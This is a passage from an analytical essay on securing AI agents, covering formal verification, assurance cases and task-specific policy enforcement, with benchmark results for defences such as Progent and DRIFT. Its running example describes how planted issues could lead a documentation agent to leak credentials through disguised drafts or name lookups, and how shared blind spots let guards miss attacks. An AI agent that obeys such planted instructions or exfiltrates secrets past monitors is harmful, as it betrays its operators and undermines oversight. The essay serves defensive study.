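| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1.0000001% |
| 1 in a million | 0.5% | 0.5001% |
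| 1 in a thousand | 0.1% | 0.1999% |

Making the proof a thousand times stronger barely changes the overall limit, whereas halving the chance of an omission halves it. The last row has by far the weakest proof but the best result.

The first proof is still worth the effort. If the chance of a violation through the paths in the world model were 20% without it, the overall limit would be about 21%. The proof lowers that limit to 1%, and after that the engineers should spend their time looking for omissions.

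The 1% is the least certain number in the calculation because it is a judgement about what the engineers may have missed and cannot be derived from a proof. The assumption that an omission always leads to a violation is too pessimistic for many physical systems. A 1% chance that a warehouse robot's designers overlooked a hazard that arises once in a hundred years adds only about 0.01% to the yearly risk. The assumption is much closer to the truth when the system faces a capable attacker.

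### Safeguarded AI changes course

ARIA has also funded the larger programme. The original plan, from early 2024, was to place advanced AI behind a "gatekeeper" that would let it act only with mathematical safety guarantees. Demonstrations in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials were supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. It cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he expected general AI models to acquire many of the needed abilities soon anyway. ARIA later dropped the next funding round for physical applications too. Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, sets out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), writing that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become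 less likely and that the programme will concentrate on tools for modelling and proof, applying them first to cybersecurity.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has £59 million in total and is due to end in late 2027. According to its page, £22 million of this goes to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. Some earlier work on physical applications continues. A team at the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described, which gives some idea of how much work a world model takes even in one industry.

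ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing quickly and cyber defence is urgent. It does not report that world models of energy grids or clinical trials proved impossible, so the change does not amount to a refutation. But the programme has moved towards systems whose surroundings are easiest to describe, and its most ambitious claim remains largely untested.

The cybersecurity call also includes a separate red team. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks building and proving a component, the red team attacks it for a week, and the builders spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. ARIA included the red team because the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit real attacks, and the trusted parts may rest on assumptions that fail in use. By the calculation above, this is sensible spending because it goes towards reducing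 the 1%.

### Learning the world model and measuring its error

When nobody can write a world model by hand, an agent might learn one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes research in which the learned model comes with a measure of its inaccuracy, called abstraction error. The model uses one simplified state to represent many real situations, and the abstraction error limits how far its predictions of what happens next and of the resulting reward can differ from reality. If the error is small, what a verifier proves about the model is approximately true of the real world.

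A serious weakness of the current estimates is that they are conservative and often static, so they assume the agent will keep meeting the same mix of situations or has already explored them all. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a rarely used shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its training data did not include the forklifts there.

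The robot found a place where the world model was wrong just by searching for reward, without any attacker. Attackers would search for such places on purpose, so an error measured in their absence is of little help to a security engineer. Testing a world model on a year of honest issue reports does not limit how badly it will predict the documentation agent's response to the first hostile one.

Delgrange proposes recalculating the error as the agent gains experience and having the verifier mark unfamiliar routes as uncertified. That would stop the robot at the shortcut. The benefit for the documentation agent is less clear, because almost every issue is text the agent has never seen, and blocking everything unfamiliar would block its work.

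For new surroundings, Delgrange also proposes having a language model write a small program to serve as the world model. A verifier would check the program against the specification and return any counterexamples, and the language model would revise it. This can expose inconsistencies quickly, but the verifier cannot check whether the program matches the warehouse, so the agent still has to observe the warehouse itself. The paper is a research agenda, and nobody has yet tested the whole loop.

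### Cheaper proofs

The effort required to write proofs used to be a strong practical objection to this approach. Verifying the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years, according to ARIA's call. CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

AI is quickly reducing the effort that formal verification takes. The call cites a 2025 benchmark in which off-the-shelf language models had to write programs from 12,504 formal specifications and prove that each program met its specification. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. These figures are already old and probably understate what current AI models can do.

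Nobody has to trust the AI model that finds a proof, because a small conventional program can check every step. But an AI system that tries huge numbers of candidate proofs may stumble on a bug that makes this checker accept a false one, so ARIA also wants teams to verify the checkers.

The benchmark supplied the specifications, but in practice somebody has to write them correctly. Suppose the developer of the documentation agent specifies that no outgoing message may contain the text of the credentials file. A program that sends the file's text in reverse satisfies this rule, and an AI model could write a valid proof that it does. Ammann expects that as proofs become more common, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, and wants tools that help people audit them.

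AI models can help with this too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having them criticise a draft specification or produce cases in which two drafts disagree. A developer who saw the backwards file would reject the rule at once, but would still have to judge less obvious cases, such as whether a page may mention the name of a private server.

Proofs that take less effort could also reduce omissions indirectly. Engineers could extend them to layers that they previously had to take on trust, such as the compiler and the processor, where Spectre exposed a gap beneath seL4's proof. ARIA wants to extend proofs to these lower layers. It notes, though, that processor behaviour is often specified only in prose documents hundreds of pages long, whose ambiguities become apparent when two implementations differ. Somebody has to decide what those documents mean before anyone can prove anything about the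 layers they describe.

### Biology, psychology and the limits of a guarantee

Critics doubt that any of this will extend far beyond software. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he thinks, engineers could hardly measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that one class of proposals would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

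The strength of this objection depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, engineers can compare each order with the list and need no theory of disease. Another of their examples is a system that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. That requires a world model linking molecular structure to disease, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies fully. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that people must learn from data.

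A general objection is that the world is too complex to model. One reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount. This is fair, although the 1% example shows how weak the resulting guarantee may be.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacking AI system only has to predict the consequences of one plan that works, while a defender's world model has to cover every plan that might work. The attacker's knowledge might also be stored in a network that nobody can audit, which would make it a level 1 world model at best.

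Proponents of building a world model finally reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. That is true, and it is valuable because outsiders can then challenge those assumptions. But some approaches assume much less than others. For example, a monitor that denies the documentation agent network access relies on facts about the computer, not about the people who read the page.

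People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, presents it as suited to AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

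The maintainer who approves the documentation agent's drafts is hard to describe in a world model. If the model allows for the maintainer approving anything, the proof can't rely on the approval step. If it assumes that the maintainer always catches a harmful command, the proof rests on a false assumption. A realistic model would have to specify which false instructions a tired maintainer would believe, and an attacker would then write one that the model had missed.

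Another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, and added that monitoring a running system would be pointless if its builders really had a guarantee. The objection to monitoring is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring checks whether it still is. Dalrymple and colleagues would switch to a trustworthy backup system when the model is no longer accurate, or certify a system only for a limited period.

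Monitoring, however, can compare the world with the world model only on the things somebody chose to measure. If the designers of the documentation agent had left name lookups out of the world model, they would probably have left them out of the monitoring too, and the stolen credentials could go out through those lookups while every measured assumption still held.

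## The case for arguing from partial understanding

A designer who cannot tell whether a world model leaves something out can still write down what the system's security depends on, what supports each point and what nobody has checked. Some researchers think designers can do no better, because nobody can fully understand an AI-driven system. They say people should argue openly from what they do understand and make somebody accountable for the rest.

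*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. The definition applies only while the system operates "within its defined scope". Developers therefore don't need certainty, but they do need good reasons for confidence and have to state where those reasons stop applying.

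### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to evidence and stated assumptions. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the idea to the 1970s, when safety engineers began to require an explanation of how a system's design and its tests together make it safe. In the 1990s, engineers began organising that explanation around individual claims.

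A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is an observation or an experiment. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims together support a larger one. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) lists the design, the development process, earlier experience, testing and formal analysis as possible sources of evidence. A red team's report and a proof about a monitor can therefore support the same case, provided its writers state how much each covers.

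Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter version of the method. Many existing cases use inductive steps, in which the smaller claims make the larger one likely but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want deductive steps, in which the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Suppose engineers argue that a test was sound because they judged the results correctly, followed a sound procedure and tested the software that will actually run. The conclusion follows only if nothing else could have spoiled the test. Bloomfield and Rushby would add that condition to the case as a separate claim, called a side condition, and look for evidence to support it.

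Any argument that works through a list needs evidence that the list is complete and that what holds for each item holds for the whole. Engineers need both if they argue that a system is secure because they have dealt with each attack on a list. The second condition is easy to overlook in security, where two tools that are harmless alone may leak a secret together.

Nobody can prove that a list of all possible attacks is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby accept an inductive step in such cases, but require whoever makes the argument to acknowledge the gap and give it special attention. While a system is still in development, a software tool can insert a placeholder claim reading "something missing here", which stays visibly unsupported until somebody deals with it. The placeholder attaches the doubt to a particular step, though it doesn't make the list more complete. The engineers in the previous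 section who saw a 1% chance of an omission in their world model would have to say which list might be incomplete and what they had done to check it.

Good evidence also has to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One popular measure of this, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

weight = (P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

Here P(*e* | *c*) is the chance of seeing the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true, and P(*e* | not *c*) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. A weight near 1 means the evidence strongly supports the claim, zero means it has no bearing on the claim, and a negative weight means it counts against the claim.

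Suppose a red team spends a day trying to extract the cloud credentials from the documentation agent and fails. If the agent cannot disclose them, the team was bound to fail. If it can, a team with one day might still fail 80% of the time. The weight is then (1 − 0.8) / (1 + 0.8), or about 0.11. An inspection of the agent's file permissions that would overlook a fault only 10% of the time has a weight of about 0.82. (Both percentages are invented.)

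Finally, the writers must search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not support the claim well enough, for example because the tests used an older version of the software. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Writers can answer a defeater by showing that it does not apply, or by changing the system or the case. Bloomfield and Rushby regard belief in the top claim as justified once the writers have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Smaller doubts may remain if someone has examined and consciously accepted them.

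### Guards that have to perceive

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts two approaches to an assurance case for an AI system. The "dependability" perspective relies mainly on the parts around the AI model. It comes from classical safety engineering, which requires near-complete understanding of every critical component. Nobody understands a trained network that well, so engineers minimise their trust in it and guard it with simpler parts, some of them conventional software with strong assurance. The "trustworthy" perspective seeks assurance mainly from the AI model itself.

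The dependability perspective resembles the proposal to treat the AI model as untrusted and enforce the policy outside it, but Bloomfield and Rushby pay more attention to guards that have to perceive the world. A self-driving car's guard can enforce a minimum distance only if it can locate the other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) presents this as a general difficulty. Any interactive system needs a model of its world to calculate what to do, and from the dependability perspective nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built by learned perception. The guard may therefore misjudge the road for the same reasons as the system it guards.

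The documentation agent's monitor can check file names without a learned component. But a guard that checks whether a correction is true, or whether a draft contains a password spelled out in words, probably needs another AI model.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several layers of defence and a guard that differs from the system it checks. How much this helps depends on how often the layers fail together. Suppose the agent drafts a harmful edit 1% of the time and the guard misses 1% of harmful edits. If their mistakes are independent, one edit in 10,000 is harmful and unnoticed. If the wording that misleads the agent also misleads the guard half the time, one in 200 is. An attacker will look for such wording, so engineers cannot assume independence just because different vendors trained the agent and the guard.

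Some checks avoid the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, note that conventional software can check the solutions to some tasks that only AI can solve. For example, a guard could run a proposed installation command in a disposable virtual machine and see whether it deletes anything, without interpreting the page the command appears on. But Bloomfield and Rushby concede that for general-purpose agents, correctness is hard even to specify, let alone check. They want AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor", so someone would still have to demonstrate that an AI model is reliable.

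The two papers differ in how much their approaches require of the AI model. In the 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a continuum and say both perspectives are needed. In the 2025 paper, they call aligning opaque AI models an intractable problem and urge engineers to pursue the safe use of AI instead of safe AI. The earlier position is easier to defend. If only an AI model can judge whether a draft is misleading, the project depends on that judgement wherever the designers put the model.

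### Claims without a specification or a right answer

Traditional safety cases start from a specification, and many also assume that testers can recognise a correct result. Developers of AI systems often have neither a specification nor a way to recognise a correct result. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and provides templates for this situation.

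Their templates replace one sweeping claim with conditional claims that developers can support without specifying everything the system should do. A constrained claim, such as "the agent is safe when it reads issues written by maintainers", holds only within stated limits. A capability-limited claim depends on something the system cannot do, such as connecting to the internet. Capability-limited claims are usually easier to support because engineers can inspect the controls that enforce the limit. Some depend instead on the AI model's tendency to refuse, and those are much harder to establish.

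Lee and colleagues propose a pattern called discovery-driven evaluation for systems whose hazards nobody can list in advance. Developers first argue deductively that the containment works. They then test the system, look for the cause of each failure they find, and show that their fix removes it. Last, they estimate the remaining risk. A developer of the documentation agent, for example, might find that instructions inside code samples mislead the AI model more often than instructions in ordinary sentences, and have the system strip out code samples before the AI model reads an issue. This explanation may be plausible but wrong, so the developer has to test the fix.

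When there is no ground truth (an agreed right answer to compare outputs with), developers can make a marginal claim that the system is at least as safe as something else. Although nobody can write down the ideal edits for next month's issues, the developer can compare how often false instructions reach readers when the agent drafts the pages and when maintainers write them alone.

Such a claim is only as reassuring as its comparator. Lee and colleagues found that comparative claims in the literature often omit whether anybody assured the comparator and what margin or threshold is acceptable. Their templates require developers to state both. Even small margins can add up over successive updates. If each new version may produce 2% more false instructions than the one before, ten updates could produce about 22% more, even though every comparison succeeded. Comparison with people is also weaker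 under attack, since an attacker will choose wording that misleads an AI model but that a human maintainer would easily dismiss.

### A small case for the documentation agent

Suppose the developer wants to claim that the documentation agent, as currently configured, cannot disclose the project's cloud credentials to an outsider. The agent would have to obtain the credentials and then get them to an outsider. The claim is true if either step is impossible, so the developer argues that both are impossible.

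| Part of the case | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Subclaim 1 | The agent cannot obtain the credentials | Its permissions exclude the credentials file, and a search of the project's files found no copy |
| Side condition for subclaim 1 | The search covered everything the agent can read, and nobody can guess the credentials | A list of the agent's folders and tools, and the credentials' length and randomness |
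| Subclaim 2 | The agent cannot get the credentials to an outsider | Engineers tried to open web connections from the agent's virtual machine, and all attempts failed |
| Side condition for subclaim 2 | The agent has no other way to reach an outsider | None yet |

The last row has a gap, because the agent drafts pages that the developer publishes, and a draft could contain the credentials in disguised form. Lee and colleagues' example of deductive reasoning is that a system without external network access cannot leak sensitive data. The step is not deductive for this agent, because the developer would release the data by approving the page. The developer therefore marks the side condition "something missing here" and relies mainly on subclaim 1.

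A colleague then looks for defeaters and notices that the engineers tested only web connections. They did not test whether the agent could look up an outside computer's name, which is how the `ping` attack sent data out. The web tests would have given the same results whether name lookups were open or blocked, so they carry no weight on that question. This is an undercutting defeater because it removes the support for subclaim 2 without showing that the subclaim is false. The top claim still stands because subclaim 1 is enough to support it, but it now depends on one barrier. The developer can restore the second barrier against direct leaks by blocking name lookups and testing the block, though the gap about drafts would remain.

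Before the developer gets that far, the colleague searches the project's history, which the agent reads to find out when a page last changed. The history contains a copy of the credentials that somebody saved by mistake a year ago and deleted the next day. The credentials still work. This is a rebutting defeater because it shows that subclaim 1 is false. The first side condition was also wrong, because the search covered the current files but not the earlier versions.

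Nothing now supports the top claim. It could still be true if name lookups happen to be blocked and the developer would spot a disguised password in every draft, but the developer has no grounds for saying so. Rewording the case will not help. The developer has to cancel the old credentials, issue new ones, and search the history as well as the current files. After that, subclaim 1 is supported again for the new credentials.

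The argument does not depend on predicting what the AI model will do, because it treats the model as untrusted. An argument that the agent never publishes a harmful instruction would be much weaker, because it would depend on somebody's judgement of each draft.

### Six conditions for accountability

An assurance case can record a gap without anyone having to address it. Dykstra wants partial understanding to be accountable and sets six necessary conditions for this, but he says that even together they do not guarantee security.

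| Condition | What it could mean for the documentation agent |
|---|---|
| Bounded scope and explicit assumptions | The claim covers one set of credentials and one configuration of the agent |
| Inspectable evidence | A reviewer can repeat the search and the connection tests without relying on the agent's account of them |
| Assigned responsibility | A named maintainer accepts the evidence and keeps the list of assumptions |
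| Visible residual unknowns | The record states that nobody has tested whether reviewers notice disguised credentials |
| Actionability | The maintainer has the information and authority to stop the agent or cancel the credentials |
| Temporal maintenance | New tools or permissions prompt the maintainer to review the claim |

This differs from ordinary risk acceptance. A company might enter "agent could leak credentials, likelihood low, accepted" in its risk register and have a manager sign it. Dykstra objects that the manager may not know what uncertainty they have accepted or what would change the assessment. He would have the company record the evidence for "low", the assumptions behind it, who owns the entry, what would invalidate it and what people can do if the problem occurs. The company may still accept the risk, and documenting it does not reduce it. But an entry about untested drafts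 can trigger more testing, restrict what the agent may publish, or expire after a month.

The evidence should also come from a source other than the agent. If the agent edits a page, writes a test for the edit, summarises the result and declares it sufficient, the developer has no independent evidence that the edit is correct. Dykstra recommends checks such as an existing set of tests that the agent did not write and cannot change. A second AI model adds little independence if it has the same prompts, tools and data.

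The conditions set no minimum level of understanding. A company could record that it does not know whether the agent can read the credentials, make someone responsible for that unknown, and go ahead. Dykstra answers that an agent should have less authority when the evidence is weaker, so this company should give its agent very little authority. He leaves open when a system should refuse to act for lack of evidence.

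Naming a responsible person can also go wrong. Dykstra warns about the "liability sink", a person who formally approves an agent's actions but lacks the time, information or authority to judge them. The company then has someone to blame without making better decisions. His condition on actionability is meant to prevent this, but a company under pressure will find it easier to appoint an owner than to give that owner time to read the evidence.

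### Documents that nobody understands

An assurance case can be complete even if nobody understands the system. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) fears that assurance is drifting towards producing documents, and that AI tools will speed this up by generating cases that look coherent. Reviewers may not notice, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand a complex system until somebody asks them to explain it step by step.

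Bloomfield therefore wants people to assess understanding itself. He borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who holds that understanding a topic means being able to use what one knows to reason, explain and act. In her account, people can understand something through simplifications that are not literally true but are "true enough" for the purpose. For example, the developer's two-step picture of a leak ignores nearly everything about the agent but is still a sound basis for deciding what to block.

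He proposes two documents. An Understanding Basis would be an argument that the available understanding is enough for a particular decision, such as whether to let the agent publish without review. Each person involved would write a Personal Understanding Statement setting out what they understand, what doubts remain and why they think their understanding is good enough for their role.

The two additional documents are meant to address an excess of documents but would add to it, and an AI tool could write both. Bloomfield's suggested tests for reviewers are more promising because a reviewer can fail them. An organisation might give reviewers a plausible case with a logical flaw, or ask them to defend a case without the AI tool that helped produce it. A maintainer who had only skimmed the case for the documentation agent would struggle to explain why the failed web connections did not rule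 out a leak through `ping`. Bloomfield calls the work preliminary and has not yet tested it in trials.

### Bias, numbers and results

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this makes confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information in favour of what one already believes, a natural concern. Outside reviewers help, but they tend to arrive late and only occasionally. In Assurance 2.0, the writers therefore consider the opposite claim throughout, and can even build a "countercase", an assurance case for the claim that the system fails. Somebody who had to argue that the documentation agent can leak credentials would start by listing ways out of the virtual machine, and would probably think of name lookups sooner than somebody confirming that web connections fail.

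This is a good answer as long as the people building the countercase try seriously to make it strong. A team facing a release deadline can write a weak countercase, rebut it and appear more rigorous than before. Even a sincere search can miss a route that an attacker knows, and Dykstra accepts that his approach turns some unknown problems into known ones but cannot eliminate the rest.

Putting numbers on confidence creates a different problem. In the red-team example, the evidence had a weight of 0.11 on the assumption that the team misses a real flaw 80% of the time. If the true figure is 50%, the weight is 0.33, and the developer has no good way to choose between the two. The problem grows when a case combines many claims. If it needs 20 subclaims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 0.95^20, or about 36%, if the doubts are independent. If all 20 depend on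 one shared doubt, the chance is 95%. Reporting either result to two decimal places would be misleading.

Bloomfield and Rushby largely agree, and in most cases they advise against putting numbers on these measures. They prefer rough judgements such as low, medium and high, along with experiments in which people vary the figures to see what matters. Using the formula this way, the developer would see that a day of red-teaming gives weak support under either assumption, and that checking the permissions is a better use of the day. But "medium" can hide as much disagreement as 0.33, so writers still have to explain how they chose it.

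There is also little evidence that assurance cases make systems more secure. Lee and colleagues' review describes how people construct the cases but does not compare failures in systems with and without them. The review found that many cases did not specify the independence, coverage or age of their evidence, and that at most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring and governance after release. Dykstra suggests measuring the share of claims that people can trace to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person. A project could score perfectly on this measure and still be easy to attack, and Dykstra admits that such measures are hard to put into practice.

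Supporters can reply that writing an assurance case is valuable because people find and fix faults along the way, such as the old credentials in the project's history, and that nobody should expect the case itself to stop an attack. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same agent with several planted flaws. One group would build an assurance case, the other would spend the same hours on an ordinary security review, and the researchers would count the flaws each group found. The second group matters because time spent on a case could go to other security work, and a developer could have blocked name lookups in the time it takes to draw up the table.

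## Can the security policy be written down in advance?

The assurance case for the documentation agent was short because it concerned one secret and the people who must not get it. Most of what a developer wants from the agent is harder to state. The instruction "Update the documentation accordingly" permits some edits and not others, but a monitor can enforce that distinction exactly only if someone has written it as exact rules.

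Phone apps mostly avoid this difficulty because their purposes and permissions are fixed, but the documentation agent's needs depend on what it finds as it works. It may discover that the installation page is wrong only when it reads an issue, and that it needs a log file only when it gets an error message. A developer who sets the permissions in advance can exclude the logs, which may stop the work, or include them all, which gives the agent more access than most requests need.

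### From "sensitive data" to files and addresses

People state policies in different terms from those software uses to enforce them, a mismatch known as the semantic gap. For example, a person might ask an agent not to share sensitive data, but the monitor enforcing that policy receives requests to open a file, run a command or contact an address. These requests don't show whether the data is sensitive or whether the action counts as sharing it.

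Conventional computers deal with this in layers. The kernel controls which programs may write to which folders, but has no information about websites. The browser does, so it controls which cookies go to which site. An agent turns a sentence directly into commands, with no layers in between where somebody could attach such rules. The rule about sharing therefore needs a separate version for the recipient of an email, the address in a web request, the text of a public page and, as the `ping` attack showed, the name in a lookup. If the agent can pick up new tools while it works, nobody can write all the versions in advance.

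The original sentence is usually incomplete too. Shaw considers it particularly hard to match a system's specification to what people need, because people describe their needs badly and much of the relevant knowledge is tacit. For example, a maintainer might never write down that an unannounced product's name must stay off public pages, because every colleague knows this rule.

### Translating one rule

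*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes automatically translating policies written in ordinary language into formal rules and verifying the result. Ideally, the rules would allow exactly the requests that the text allows, in every state the system can reach. A state might include the contents of the files, the approvals given so far and what the agent has already done. Nobody can check this agreement directly, because the text may have several meanings. Any automatic procedure that compares it with the rules has to interpret it and may do so wrongly.

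The paper divides the remaining work into three research problems, called grounding, checkability and synthesis. All three arise with a single sentence: "Do not put sensitive data on a public page unless a maintainer has approved it." A translator might turn it into these rules:

- Sensitive data is any text from the `config` and `secrets` folders.
- A public page is any file in the documentation folder.
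- Refuse to write sensitive data to a public page unless the list of approvals includes that page.

Grounding means connecting the words to things the monitor can recognise. It fails here if the project's history contains an old password. The history is in neither folder, so the rules allow the agent to publish the password, although everyone would call it sensitive.

Checkability means being able to establish reliably that the rules match the text. The sentence doesn't specify whether an approval covers one version of a page or all later versions too, but the rules make the approval permanent. If the maintainer meant one version and a second AI model compares the text with the rules using the other reading, it will wrongly report a match. The paper suggests restricting the format of the text and the rules. For example, a form with a field for how long an approval lasts would have revealed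 the ambiguity.

Synthesis means producing rules with a known limit on how far they depart from the text, and revising them as the task changes. For example, the developer might add that the same restriction applies to the release notes. If the translator then rewrites all the rules and leaves out the `secrets` folder, each remaining rule still looks reasonable, and the developer can't measure what is missing.

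*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns of similar errors when an AI model translates policies into Datalog, a logic language. The model may omit a clause, misstate a condition or add a rule that the text does not support. The paper recommends checking, before anyone uses the rules, that every requirement in the text has at least one rule (coverage) and that every rule is based on a requirement (faithfulness). A coverage check might catch an omitted clause. Neither check can reveal that the text omits the unannounced product, because both only compare the rules with the text.

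*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that an AI model omitted fewer refusals and wrote fewer incomplete conditions when it translated policies in stages than when it used a single prompt. It concludes that the main difficulty is interpreting and validating the text, not writing the code. Missing refusals are especially dangerous because they are easy to overlook. An agent that lacks a permission it needs will stop and its user will complain, but an extra permission causes no visible problem until an attacker finds it.

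Rules drafted by an AI model can be more complete than rules written by hand. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl and Maisel, 2026) describes a loop in which a model drafts rules from an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents, and a critic looks for faults. On a medical benchmark, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the source text than the hand-coded rules of earlier work. That is a good reason to use AI models for drafting, but a rule that covers a requirement can still state it incorrectly.

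### Policies written for each task

Some systems write a new policy for every request. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents one called Conseca. Before the agent starts, an AI model writes the policy from the user's request, the tool documentation and any context a developer has chosen to trust. Ordinary software then enforces it. That model never reads the emails or web pages the agent will encounter, so text planted there cannot change the policy.

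In the worked example, Alice asks an agent to answer urgent emails about work. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids the agent from deleting any email. Each rule comes with a reason that people can audit. The example also shows, probably unintentionally, how hard it is to translate intentions into rules. According to the stated reason for the recipient rule, the recipient must be on a list of users, but the rule accepts any address at the company. The subject-line rule would also block a reply with the subject "Server down".

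Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 office tasks. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, 12.0 with Conseca, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. The security test consisted of one planted email asking the agent to forward messages about urgent security flaws. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

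Because the trial was so small, that exception matters more than the averages. A policy writer that sees only trusted material cannot predict what "carry out the tasks in my manager's email" will require. Trusting more material would make the policy more accurate but would also give attackers more ways to influence the policy. For example, the prototype trusts file names, which would be risky in a public repository where strangers can propose files.

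Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change during the task. An AI model writes the initial policy from the request and proposes updates after reading the tools' results. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the actions allowed by the old policy *P* with those allowed by the new policy *P′*:

- If allowed(*P′*) ⊆ allowed(*P*), the update takes effect automatically, because it adds no permissions.
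- Otherwise, the update is an expansion and needs approval.

If an issue reports an error on the installation page, the documentation agent may need permission to edit that page. A planted issue could lead the AI model to propose access to the cloud credentials. Both are expansions, and the solver detects both, but it cannot determine which one the developer would want.

On AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test CaMeL and FIDES, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved the agent's ability to complete its tasks. In this test, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. This made the test demanding, but it also meant that the solver's check blocked nothing, so the 1.0% figure depends on how well the AI model wrote and updated the policies. Without updates, the initial policy reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed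 the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

Villa and colleagues warn that hostile tool results may cause Progent's update mechanism to relax the policy. The solver prevents this without approval, so the protection depends on whoever approves making good decisions.

DRIFT (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a policy based only on the request, which lists the expected tool calls and the values their arguments may take. If the agent makes a call that departs from the list, an AI model called the validator classifies it. DRIFT approves calls that only read data. For calls that change data or contact third parties, the validator judges whether they fit the user's intention, and DRIFT asks the user about any that do not. Another component removes from tool outputs any instructions that conflict with the request.

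The researchers added these parts one at a time to an agent based on GPT-4o-mini and tested each version on AgentDojo.

| Protection | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed policy written from the request | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Policy that the validator can extend | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| The same, with conflicting instructions removed | 57.3% | 1.4% |

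Fixing the policy in advance lowered the agent's performance by about 20 percentage points. Letting the validator extend the policy recovered 15 of those points but more than doubled the rate of successful attacks. The fixed policy did much worse on tasks that took three or more steps, and three steps is still short for software work.

Approving all reading lets the documentation agent read the credentials and then leak them through any page it is allowed to write. These figures may not capture this risk.

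### Plans and policies that must change

Xiang and colleagues, who would let plans and policies change during a task, give an example of a fixed rule that is too strict for one request and too loose for another. CaMeL's rule for sending money requires the recipient to come from the user. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the recipient's details come from the email. If the user asks it to pay Joe back for a bouquet, the rule allows the recipient, but the agent may look up the price online, where an attacker can plant a higher one. The rule does not restrict the amount, so the agent overpays.

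*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how well defences work when the agent cannot plan everything in advance. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, daily life and managing GitHub repositories, and average about seven steps. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and to follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying.

| Protection | Harmless tasks completed: GPT-4o / Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attacks that succeeded: GPT-4o / Gemini 2.5 Pro |
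|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% / 51.7% | 37.8% / 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% / 25.0% | 1.7% / 1.6% |
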